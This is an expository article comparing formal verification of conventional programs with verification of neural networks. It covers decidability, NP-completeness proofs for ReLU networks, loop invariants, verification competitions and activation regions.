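# Neural networks versus programs as targets of formal verification

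## What is verified in a program, and what in a neural network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as required on every input it can receive. Chip makers and developers of safety-critical software have long relied on it. Newer research applies it to trained neural networks, the layered numerical functions used in image classifiers, some aircraft controllers and many other systems. The two uses share a vocabulary and several algorithms, but a person writes a program line by line, while a network's behaviour comes from numbers set automatically during training.

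*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces both program verification and neural networks back to Alan Turing. In 1949 Turing proved that a routine for computing factorials always stops and returns the right number. He proved a small lemma for each instruction and then combined the lemmas. A year earlier he had described "unorganized machines", a very simple ancestor of today's networks, but for decades almost nobody connected the two ideas.

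### Properties and counterexamples

A verifier takes an artefact f and a property, also called a specification. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the usual form for networks as follows, and it serves equally well for programs:

for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The precondition P defines the permitted inputs, and the postcondition Q states what must be true of the output. A counterexample is a permitted input whose output violates Q. One counterexample refutes the property, and anyone can check it by running the program or network on that input. A proof is harder to check because it has to cover every permitted input.

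A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require every formal method to be sound but not necessarily complete. No algorithm can decide correctness for every program, so a sound tool has to give up full automation, generality or completeness. An incomplete tool will sometimes raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct program or network. The scoring of VNN-COMP, the annual contest for network verifiers, also prioritises soundness over completeness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 10 points for a correct verdict, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and a penalty of 150 for a wrong answer.

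The properties checked in SV-COMP, a software verification competition, give a fair picture of what people verify in programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists six properties for C programs. One is memory safety, which means that every pointer the program follows and every release of memory is valid, and that the program never loses track of memory it has allocated. Others are that signed integers never overflow and that the program terminates. None of these depends on what the program is for. A payroll system and a pacemaker should both be free of invalid pointers, and the rules of C already define what "invalid" means.

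Programmers can also state their own properties as assertions, which are conditions that must be true whenever execution reaches a given line. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example using SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1). Mathematically, SoftSign never decreases, so the example program asserts that softsign(x2) ≥ softsign(x1) whenever x2 ≥ x1. The assertion fails in 32-bit arithmetic because of rounding. In the counterexample, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input larger by about three millionths gives roughly 0.93749994.

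The standard property of a network looks quite different. It is local robustness, which for a classifier f, a given input c and a small distance ε reads:

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε ⇒ argmax f(x) = argmax f(c)

Here argmax picks the class with the highest score, so the formula requires the predicted class to stay the same for every input within distance ε of c. Albarghouthi's example is a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels, where each of the 784 brightness values can change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pixels are real numbers, the permitted set contains infinitely many images, so testing cannot cover them all.

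Local robustness is a narrower property than memory safety, which covers every execution of a program. It covers only a small region around one image, and a verifier has to start again for the next image. It also doesn't require the network to label the image correctly, so a network that labels a 7 as a 1 throughout that region is still locally robust there. People settle for local robustness because nobody can write down the real requirement. Turing could check a routine against the mathematical definition of a factorial, which is known as checking functional correctness. Albarghouthi calls functional correctness unrealistic for deep learning because no formula defines a picture of a cat, which is why people train a network to recognize one.

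The best-known benchmark in neural network verification, ACAS Xu, is a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. These networks compress a very large table of rules. Urban and Miné point out that where such an exact reference exists, one could ask how far the network ever strays from it. The benchmark also includes properties that engineers wrote from knowledge of the task. One requires the score for "do nothing" to stay below 1,500 when the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away and the network's own aircraft is fast (the network picks the action with the lowest score). Such properties are closer to what a customer would want proved, but an expert has to think of each one.

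In SV-COMP, the competition for software verifiers, each task consists of a program, a property and the expected verdict. In VNN-COMP, its counterpart for neural networks, the true verdict is generally unknown beforehand, so when two tools disagree, the organisers side with the one that reports a violation only if its counterexample is valid.

### One small network, written twice

A feed-forward network is a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a simple function, called the activation, to each resulting number. The most common activation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Every input goes through the same matrix multiplications in the same order.

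A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

The first weight matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second has the single row (1, 1), and the added constants are all zero. The same function as a C program needs two if-statements, one for each ReLU:

```c
float network(float x1, float x2) {
    float h1 = x1 + x2;
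    if (h1 < 0) h1 = 0;
    float h2 = x1 - x2;
    if (h2 < 0) h2 = 0;
    return h1 + h2;
}
```

Suppose the property to verify is that y never exceeds 2. Ignoring rounding for now, the sum of the two ReLUs equals the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, none of which can exceed 2 on the permitted inputs. So the property is true, and the bound is exact because y = 2 whenever x1 = 1. The stronger property that y never exceeds 1.5 is false, with (1, 0) as a counterexample.

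A verifier usually checks whether any numbers satisfy the input ranges, the three equations and the negated property, y > 2, all at once. Any such numbers form a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds. VNN-COMP also uses this convention, so its specification files describe the violation a tool should look for.

The example also shows how a sound tool can raise a false alarm. Suppose a verifier keeps only a separate range for each value. It computes that x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2, and it computes the same range for h2. It then concludes that y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 2, because h1 and h2 can never both equal 2.

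### The main families of tools

SMT solving encodes the program or network and the negated property as one logical formula with arithmetic, and a solver checks whether any values make it true. Abstract interpretation runs the program or network on sets of values. It encloses each set in a simple shape, such as a box, so that whatever holds for the shape holds for every value inside. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers and records which inputs would take each path. Model checking explores every reachable state of a finite model of the system. In interactive proof, a person guides the argument and a proof assistant checks each step. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, bounds the output in each, and splits again any case whose bound is too loose to decide the property.

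Branch and bound is an old method from optimisation that now dominates neural network verification, while the other methods developed through work on programs and hardware. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, combines branch and bound with a fast way of propagating linear bounds through the layers on graphics processors. Manino and colleagues also consider this combination the most effective at present.

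### Where the two artefacts differ

A feed-forward network has no loops. Albarghouthi defines networks as directed acyclic graphs, in which data moves only from inputs to outputs. Recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text, have a loop, but the number of passes is the length of the input, so one can unroll the loop before running the network. In a program, the number of passes may depend on the data in ways that only running the program reveals.

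Networks are also very wide. Each neuron in a fully connected layer takes every output of the previous layer as input, whereas a line of ordinary code tends to use only a few variables. For example, a layer of 100 neurons, each connected to all 784 pixels of a digit image, has 78,400 weights.

Much of a program's behaviour lies in its branches, that is, in which test succeeded and which function ran. This is much less true of networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that, for most of the systems tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. *TensorFuzz* (2018) similarly observes that different inputs often run the same lines and take the same branches but still produce interestingly different results. Both papers concern testing rather than proof, but the same point applies to verification. In a network,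 dense arithmetic determines much of the behaviour that branches would determine in a program. The small example has two if-statements partly because of how its ReLU is written, and a numerical library may well compute the same maximum without any branch.

Training sets a neural network's weights. Pei and colleagues describe developers as influencing the rules a network learns only indirectly, through the data, the input features and the layout of the layers. Urban and Miné add that training is highly non-deterministic, which makes it a poor fit for an industry whose standards call for engineers to trace how each piece of software was developed.

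The intermediate values in a neural network have no assigned meaning. When a programmer names a variable "altitude", the person verifying the program can tell what ought to be true of it and write that down as an intermediate claim for a proof to rest on, but nobody decided what a network's h1 should stand for. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Fleming, 2019) contrasts the explicit decision logic of ordinary software with the opaque logic of a network. To explain their method, Pei and colleagues draw a network with neurons labelled "Nose" and "Red", which supposes that a neuron may still come to stand for something that nobody assigned to it.

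Manino and colleagues instead name two crucial differences between verifying software and verifying neural networks. A software verifier must follow the finite number formats that the machine uses, and it must make assumptions about memory and external libraries. These differences come from the custom of treating a network as a function on real numbers, not from the network's structure. Both requirements also apply to a network once it is written in C.

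### Three views of the gap

Albarghouthi is optimistic that decades of work on program proofs can be applied to neural networks, because "neural networks are programs", if ugly ones. His book writes network properties in the style of Hoare logic, the classic notation for program proofs. It then adapts solver-based methods to networks, followed by abstract interpretation with boxes and more elaborate shapes. He expects proofs about networks to keep Turing's pattern of one lemma per operation, and the methods in the book do. However, he acknowledges that the solver-based methods do not scale well and that the abstraction-based ones tend to lose precision as the operations accumulate. The methods can therefore be used on networks, but the fact that networks are programs does not establish how well they will perform.

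Urban and Miné compare neural network verification with the verification of aircraft software, which they call a "golden standard". Avionics certification rules have accepted formal proof as evidence since the 2010s, and they describe several tools that check one another's assumptions. Frama-C checks individual C functions against written contracts, and solvers discharge 95% of the resulting proof obligations automatically. Those proofs assume that there are no invalid pointers or overflows, which a second tool, Astrée, establishes for the whole program. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, then ensures that properties proved for the source code also hold for the binary. Urban and Miné find that network verification falls short of this standard. Most of it covers only the trained network and leaves out data preparation and training. It more often addresses local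 robustness than global properties, and many of its proofs ignore rounding.

The standard is demanding, and the nature of neural networks explains only part of their distance from it. Astrée proves the absence of run-time errors, and some of these, such as invalid pointer accesses, are unlikely in a chain of matrix products. The absence of such errors is also easier to state than robustness, which partly explains the difference between the two verification records. Urban and Miné do not reject Albarghouthi's programme. They propose abstract interpretation as a common theory for analysing critical systems that contain both programs and neural networks, but they disagree with Albarghouthi about how much to require before trusting the result.

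Cordeiro and colleagues think that the field has put too much of its effort into faster algorithms and too little into languages and specifications. Much of their evidence concerned VNN-LIB, the format in which most tools read properties. When they wrote, VNN-LIB had no formally defined syntax or semantics and could describe only one network at a time. Writing out the one-line robustness formula in it for an image classifier took a couple of thousand lines.

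They also describe an "embedding gap" between the things a user cares about and the vectors a network receives. Suppose an input can only be "yes" or "no", coded as 1 and 0. If the specification allows only those two values, the verifier has to check separate cases, and the computation required rises steeply with the number of such inputs. The usual shortcut is to allow everything from 0 to 1, but then the verifier must also cover meaningless inputs such as 0.97. Because of the embedding gap, after proving a property of the network, someone must still show that the proof carries over to the network together with its encoding and decoding steps, and then to the program around it.

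Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) have since answered part of the complaint in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which gives the standard a formal grammar, a type system and a semantics. They also checked the standard's internal consistency in a proof assistant. The new version allows several networks in one query and gives access to hidden layers. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version in the new format. But ONNX, the file format that holds the networks, still has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues work around this by stating what any network format would have to define and leaving the definitions open.

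Programs are not always written in languages with a clear formal semantics. Beyer and Strejček describe such a semantics as "painfully missing" for C and Java, and SV-COMP has begun trials of SV-LIB, a new language designed to have one.

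## Does the absence of loops make verification easier?

A program's loops may run an unknown number of times, while a feed-forward network has no loops. This difference determines whether an algorithm can, in principle, answer every verification question about a program or network. It has much less effect on how long verification takes in practice.

### What loops cost a program verifier

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. If a function halts(p, x) always gave the right answer, one could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and calls halts(p, p), then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops forever". When run on its own text, D would stop exactly when the function's answer is that it doesn't, so no such function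 can exist.

Verification has the same limit. Any program can be given a last line with an assertion that always fails. Execution reaches that line only if the original program stops, so a verifier that could always decide whether the assertion fails would also solve the halting problem. Henry Rice generalised this result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, if a property concerns what a program computes (as opposed to how its text looks), and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide it for all programs.

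Both theorems assume that programs have unlimited memory, and both concern a single algorithm that must work for every program. They don't rule out a proof about a particular program, but the verifier needs a way to handle that program's loops.

The simplest way to handle a loop is bounded model checking, which copies the loop body k times and translates the resulting loop-free program into one formula for a solver. If the formula has no solution, the program is correct for up to k passes, but pass k + 1 may still go wrong.

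To cover any number of passes, a proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass through the loop. For example, this loop adds up the numbers from 0 to n − 1:

```c
int i = 0, sum = 0;
while (i < n) {
    sum = sum + i;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

Pirzada, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CONVER*, use the invariant sum = i(i − 1)/2 for a sum of this kind. It holds before the first pass, when both variables are 0. If it holds before some pass, then afterwards the sum is i(i − 1)/2 + i = i(i + 1)/2, which is the same statement for i + 1. When the loop ends with i = n, the sum must therefore be n(n − 1)/2. (A complete proof also needs n ≥ 0 and the invariant i ≤ n, so that the loop cannot end with i above n.)

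A solver can quickly check a proposed invariant like this one. Finding one is harder, because a statement can be true on every pass and still be useless in the proof. In the loop above, sum ≥ 0 is always true. But sum ≥ 0 alone allows i to be −5 and sum to be 0, and one pass from there would make sum −5. The loop never reaches that state, but the proof has to exclude it, for instance by adding i ≥ 0 to the invariant.

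No algorithm can find a suitable, checkable invariant for every correct program. If one could, a verifier could run it alongside a search for a counterexample. One of the two would always succeed, so the verifier could solve the halting problem.

Abstract interpretation finds invariants automatically but loses some precision. Suppose a loop starts with i = 0 and adds 1 as long as i < 100. An analysis that tracks the range of i gets [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and needs a hundred rounds to settle. With an unknown limit, it might never settle. Patrick and Radhia Cousot, who introduced abstract interpretation in the 1970s, dealt with this through widening, in which the analysis replaces a bound with infinity if it keeps moving. The range becomes [0, ∞), which is an invariant because another pass doesn't change it. The analysis can then use the test i < 100 to shrink the range to [0, 100].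 In the earlier loop, however, no test limits the sum, so an analysis with ranges would lose every upper bound on it.

### Invariants written by language models

Language models are a promising source of invariants because a wrong guess does no harm if a sound tool checks it. Pirzada and colleagues built ConVer, a tool for C programs with one main assertion. A language model proposes a contract for each function, consisting of a precondition, a postcondition and a list of the variables the function may change. It also proposes loop invariants where unrolling isn't enough. ESBMC, a bounded model checker, then checks the assertion with every function call replaced by its contract, and separately checks each function's code against its contract. If a check fails, the language model gets the counterexample and revises the contract, for up to ten rounds.

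ConVer succeeded on 82% to 96% of 45 simple programs, typically under 100 lines, depending on the language model. It succeeded on only six or seven of 11 programs with recursion or heavy use of loops. Four of these 11 failed with every model, including two that compute the running totals of an array. Pirzada and colleagues attribute the failures to complex invariants that span several functions. They had already made the tasks easier, for example by limiting one running-total program to eight elements. They had also left out three programs on tree structures because ESBMC's contracts could not express the postconditions.

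These numbers mainly measure how well language models write contracts, and each configuration ran only once. The three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3.5-Plus) were not the strongest of their time. On 24 larger programs, ESBMC alone verified 10 and ConVer verified 11 to 15 depending on the model, so a stronger model would probably do better on the loops too. Even then, ConVer would fail on some correct programs, as every sound method must by Rice's theorem.

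### A feed-forward network needs no invariant

Each operation in a feed-forward network runs only once, so a single formula covers every run, whereas bounded model checking of a program covers only runs up to a set length. Abstract interpretation needs only one pass through the layers and no widening.

Verification of ReLU networks is also decidable, even though there are infinitely many real-valued inputs. For each combination of ReLUs being on or off, the problem is linear, so linear programming can determine whether any permitted input violates the property. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ such combinations. A verifier that tries them all is sound and complete, provided that linear inequalities describe both the permitted inputs and the outputs. The small example network has only four combinations, but a network from the ACAS Xu benchmark has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations,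 more than 10⁹⁰.

### Why ReLU verification is NP-complete

Probably no method avoids this exponential growth for all networks. In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who built the Reluplex solver for ACAS Xu, argued that the problem is NP-complete. A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

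For a network, the "yes" answer means a counterexample exists. The opposite question, whether the property holds, is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) points out that complete verifiers answer this question when they certify a network. A true property may have no short proof, although a false one always has a short refutation.

In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) accept the 2017 result but identify errors in both halves of its proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues proposed guessing an input and running the network on it. But an input consists of real numbers, and the proof did not limit how many digits they need. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on-or-off choice for each ReLU as the certificate. These choices leave a linear program with rational coefficients, and if the program has a solution,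 it has one with a reasonable number of digits. Their proof requires rational weights and covers every piecewise linear activation. It also implies that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

The other half of the proof must show that the verification problem is as hard as anything in NP. The standard method is to translate a known NP-complete problem, in this case 3-SAT, into the verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as (a or not b or c), each with three variables or negated variables. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The translation must produce a network and a property that has a counterexample exactly when such a choice exists.

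Network inputs are numbers, so the translation first has to force each one to be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Manino and colleagues do this with the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1), for x between 0 and 1. Up to x = 1/2, the ReLU outputs 0 and the expression equals x. Above 1/2, the expression equals x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x. It is therefore zero only at 0 and 1, and positive in between.

The clause (a or not b or c) becomes

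1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

Each of the terms a, 1 − b and c equals 1 if that part of the clause is true and 0 if it is false. If at least one part is true, the ReLU's input is zero or negative, and the whole expression equals 1. All three parts are false only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, in which case the ReLU's input is 1 and the expression equals 0.

The finished network has two outputs, the sum of the clause expressions and the sum of the variable expressions. For a formula with m clauses, the property to verify is that no input makes both the clause output m and the variable output 0. Any counterexample is a choice of values that satisfies the formula. The network needs only one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so the translation is quick. A polynomial-time verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

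The translation fails without the expression for the variables. Setting every variable to 1/2 would then satisfy every clause, because three halves add up to more than 1. The 2017 proof had this flaw. It required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε for a small number ε, but every x between 0 and 1 meets that condition, including 1/2. Sälzer and Lange point out the mistake and give a working replacement, as do Manino and colleagues.

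### Very simple networks are already hard

Even simple networks can be hard to verify. An earlier version of Sälzer and Lange's work, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), showed that one layer is enough for NP-hardness. The 2022 proof uses a network with one hidden layer and one output, and a property that only limits individual inputs and outputs.

Sälzer and Lange fit the whole formula into one output by adding |x − 1/2| for each variable, written with two ReLUs, and subtracting a ReLU for each clause. For inputs between 0 and 1, each variable contributes at most 1/2, reaching that maximum only at 0 or 1. Each false clause lowers the total. With n variables, the output therefore equals n/2 only if every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. In a further construction, every weight and constant is −c, 0 or d, where c and d can be any positive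 rational numbers.

Narrow networks can also be hard to verify. Bournez and colleagues prove that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks with at most four neurons per layer, as long as the number of layers can grow. With one neuron per layer the problem takes polynomial time, and with two its complexity is still unknown.

### Bounded and unbounded computation

Verification is NP-complete for these networks and undecidable for programs in general, but it is decidable for some restricted classes of program. If a program has no loops or recursion and each of its variables has a fixed number of bits, one can translate it into a Boolean formula, and whether some input makes it fail is again an NP-complete question. Verification is also decidable for a program with loops if its memory is finite, because a run that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. This helps little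 in practice, since a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states. The difference in decidability is between bounded and unbounded computation, and networks can be of either kind.

Bournez and colleagues demonstrate this by repeatedly applying one ReLU network to its own output. The network has four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons per layer. They ask whether any starting point in one box ever reaches another box. If the run is limited to T steps, the difficulty depends on how T is written. In unary notation, where a limit of a million takes a million strokes, the problem is NP-complete. In binary notation, a million takes only 20 digits, so a short input can describe a very long run. The problem is then NEXP-complete, and even checking a proposed counterexample can take exponential time. Without a step limit, the problem is undecidable.

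The proof constructs a network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape. The contents of the tape are stored as a single number between 0 and 1, written in base 4, where the digit 1 stands for a 0 on the tape and the digit 3 stands for a 1. The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the leading 3 leaves 0.4375, which encodes the rest of the tape, 0, 1. Valid numbers never begin with the digit 2, so there is a gap between tapes that start with 0 and tapes that start with 1, and a continuous function such as a ReLU network can distinguish them. Most points in the starting box don't encode any tape, so one of the network's four values is a flag that becomes positive when the simulation reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero.

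This theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Every shift of the tape multiplies an error by 4, and a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about twelve base-4 digits. The construction also needs a network that stretches distances. Bournez and colleagues believe that the two harder cases do not arise for networks that never stretch distances, but they have not proved it.

People apply networks repeatedly, above all in control, where a network chooses an action, the system moves, and the network chooses again. Ten control steps amount to a feed-forward network ten times as deep. A guarantee for all future steps needs an invariant, just as it does for a program loop. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, cersyve, a trained network supplies the invariant by marking out a region of states. The verifier has to prove that every state in the region is safe and that the system never leaves it. Ladner and colleagues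 report that three tools solved all 12 of these problems in 2026, although the systems had only two to six state variables.

### Other activations, number formats and architectures

The decision procedure for ReLU networks relies on their linear pieces. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), contains an exponential and has no such pieces. In 2023 Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved that exact verification for a particular family of smooth activations is decidable if and only if an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that involves addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Whether such an algorithm exists is an old question of Alfred Tarski's. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

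Allowing a small tolerance removes this obstacle. In the version that Bournez and colleagues study, a verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within a distance δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is allowed. This problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, even with six neurons per layer. The theorem assumes that an algorithm can compute the activation in polynomial time, and it doesn't cover the attention mechanism of transformers.

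Quantised networks replace real numbers with integers of a few bits to save memory and energy. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that verifying such networks bit by bit is PSPACE-hard when the property can use operations on individual bits, even though the networks use only a finite set of values. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. For an ordinary 8-bit network, however, the problem stays in NP, because one can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. The extra difficulty must come from very wide numbers, which can be exponentially longer than the problem's description when their width is written in binary.

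Some networks accept inputs of any size. For one fixed size, a verifier can unroll them and treat them as feed-forward, but a property that covers all sizes involves unbounded computation. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. For graph networks, which pass messages along the edges of a graph, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange proved in 2023 that no algorithm can always decide whether a network that classifies whole graphs ever produces a given output. Their theorem assumes graphs of unlimited size with sufficiently rich labels. For networks that classify single nodes, the question is decidable if there is a fixed limit on the number of neighbours per node.

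For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, the answer depends on the kind of attention, the mechanism by which each position in a text draws information from others. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that verification is EXPSPACE-complete if each position draws on exactly one other, so the problem is solvable in principle but may require exponential memory. The proof uses transformers that count up to very large numbers, so transformers that cannot do this may be easier to verify. The paper also cites a 2026 result by Sälzer and colleagues that verification is undecidable for softmax attention, the usual kind in language models, when numbers have finite but unlimited precision.

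A deployed language model has a maximum text length and a fixed precision, so verifying it is decidable. But *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sound verifier which can only query the model may have to try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. This bound doesn't apply to a verifier that can also read the model's weights.

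### Worst-case hardness and running time

All of these theorems concern the hardest cases. NP-hardness means that no polynomial-time method works for every network unless P equals NP. It does not show whether the networks people train are among the difficult ones.

A benchmark built from the 3-SAT translation shows that worst-case difficulty may predict little about difficulty in practice. Manino and colleagues generated 96 networks, whose correct verdicts they knew in advance, from formulas with 5 to 144 variables. To make a satisfiable formula, they chose values for the variables and added only clauses that those values satisfied. To make an unsatisfiable formula, they started from the contradiction "x and not x" and repeatedly replaced a clause C with the pair "C or z" and "C or not z", which together are equivalent to C.

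VNN-COMP has a similar benchmark, SAT ReLU, whose main purpose is to catch verifiers that give wrong answers. In 2026 it had 100 formulas with 2 to 100 variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, four of the 13 tools solved all of them, and three tools received penalties for wrong or unsupported answers. In the same contest, the best tool solved only 38 of 60 robustness problems on trained image classifiers. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the robustness problems were selected partly for their difficulty and the image classifiers are much larger than the SAT ReLU networks. The SAT ReLU results do show that a network can encode an NP-complete problem and still be easy for today's tools.

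Undecidability is an equally poor guide to how hard verification is in practice. Proving the absence of run-time errors is undecidable for C programs in general, yet Astrée does it for real aircraft software, partly because engineers write such software in a restricted style, without recursion or dynamic memory.

A better predictor of difficulty for networks would probably be the number of unstable neurons, the ReLUs that are on for some permitted inputs and off for others. Bournez and colleagues say this number governs the performance of complete solvers in practice, and they list a complexity theory based on it as an open problem.

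## Are activation patterns the same thing as program paths?

The activation pattern of a ReLU network records which ReLUs are on and which are off for a given input. When the small example network runs as a C program, each pattern corresponds to one path through the two if-statements. A ReLU network therefore resembles a loop-free program with very many branches, and researchers have tried many of the known path-exploration methods on these networks.

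### Symbolic execution

In 1976 James King proposed symbolic execution as a compromise between testing a program and proving it correct. A symbolic execution tool replaces the inputs with symbols, here a for x1 and b for x2. After the first line of the network's code, h1 holds a + b. The next line tests whether h1 is negative. The answer depends on the input, so the tool follows both branches and records the condition for each, a + b < 0 for one and a + b ≥ 0 for the other. Each branch forks again at the second if-statement.

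The conditions along a path form its path condition. When a path reaches an assertion, the tool uses a solver to check whether any input satisfies the path condition and violates the assertion. The tool also uses the solver to find and drop infeasible paths, whose conditions contradict each other.

The main weakness of symbolic execution is path explosion. Thirty if-statements in a row can produce over a billion paths, and a loop can produce a separate path for every possible number of passes. It is therefore better known for finding bugs than for proving their absence. KLEE, a widely used tool from 2008, generates a test input for each path it completes, which is useful even if it never completes them all. The solver can also fail on a single path, for example if the program computes a cryptographic hash and compares the result with a constant.

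### One pattern, one affine function

The second problem disappears in ReLU networks. As long as the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. The whole network then computes an affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The example network has four patterns, and the two diagonals of the input square separate them:

| h1 | h2 | Path condition | Part of the square | Output | Largest output |
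|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 > 0 | right | y = 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 < 0 | top | y = x1 + x2 | 2 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 < 0, x1 − x2 > 0 | bottom | y = x1 − x2 | 2 |
| off | off | x1 + x2 < 0, x1 − x2 < 0 | left | y = 0 | 0 |

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that the inputs with a given pattern form a convex region. In the first layer, each ReLU divides the input space along a flat boundary. The boundary of a ReLU in a later layer can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier ReLU, so it is flat within any single region of the earlier layers. Each region is therefore what remains after a series of straight cuts, as linear programming requires.

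Two patterns can also compute the same function. For example, if every ReLU in one layer is off, the output is constant whichever earlier ReLUs are on. Hanin and Rolnick therefore distinguish activation regions from linear regions, where the network computes a single affine function. A linear region may consist of several activation regions and need not be convex.

### Proof by cases

Suppose a verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. It could solve one linear program for each of the four patterns, much as a symbolic execution tool would. Branch and bound instead tries to check several patterns at once. It uses a linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. The relaxed network allows every value the real one can produce and some it cannot, so its maximum may be too high but never too low.

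For the example network, the search goes as follows:

```
all inputs        y ≤ 3    too loose, split h1
├─ h1 off         y ≤ 2    proved
└─ h1 on          y ≤ 3    too loose, split h2
   ├─ h2 off      y ≤ 2    proved
   └─ h2 on       y ≤ 2    proved
```

In the "on" case, splitting h1 leaves the bound at 3 because of the corner where x1 = x2 = 1. There h1 is 2 and the input to h2 is 0, so h2 is 0, but the relaxation allows it to be as high as 1. After the second split, no ReLU on that side of the tree needs a relaxation, so the bounds are exact.

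The proof has three leaves instead of four, because the leaf "h1 off" covers two patterns. This saves no work on such a small network, because the verifier computed five bounds, while solving every pattern separately would have taken only four linear programs. But in a network with 300 ReLUs, a leaf that closes after ten splits covers up to 2²⁹⁰ patterns. Plain symbolic execution has no equivalent, because it can abandon a path early only if the path condition becomes infeasible.

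The order of the splits affects the size of the search tree. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose which ReLU to split next.

### How many patterns are there?

Many of the 2ⁿ conceivable patterns of a network with n ReLUs may be infeasible. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the exact maximum for a network with one hidden layer. With d inputs, it can have at most

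C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

linear regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k ReLUs out of n. The example network reaches its maximum of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Ten ReLUs on two inputs allow 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, far fewer than the 1,024 conceivable patterns. If there are at least as many inputs as ReLUs, however, the sum equals 2ⁿ.

Deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones because their layers can fold the input space. Consider the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) for x between 0 and 1. It rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so both halves of the interval map to the same outputs. The next layer's effect on those outputs therefore appears twice along the original interval. Ten such layers contain 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 linear pieces, while a single layer of 20 ReLUs produces at most 21.

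Montúfar and colleagues use folding to show how many regions a deep network can have. For L layers of n ReLUs each and d inputs, where d divides n, the maximum is at least

(n/d)^(d(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)]

For three layers of 32 ReLUs on two inputs, this gives 16⁴ × 529, or about 35 million.

Hanin and Rolnick trained networks of exactly this size and found only thousands of regions. Their theory predicts about N²/2 regions for a network with N ReLUs and two inputs, or 4,608 for these 96-ReLU networks. They trained the networks to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task where extra regions should help. The number of regions rose during training but never exceeded a small multiple of its initial value. A single layer of 96 ReLUs could have up to 4,657 regions, so depth added very little.

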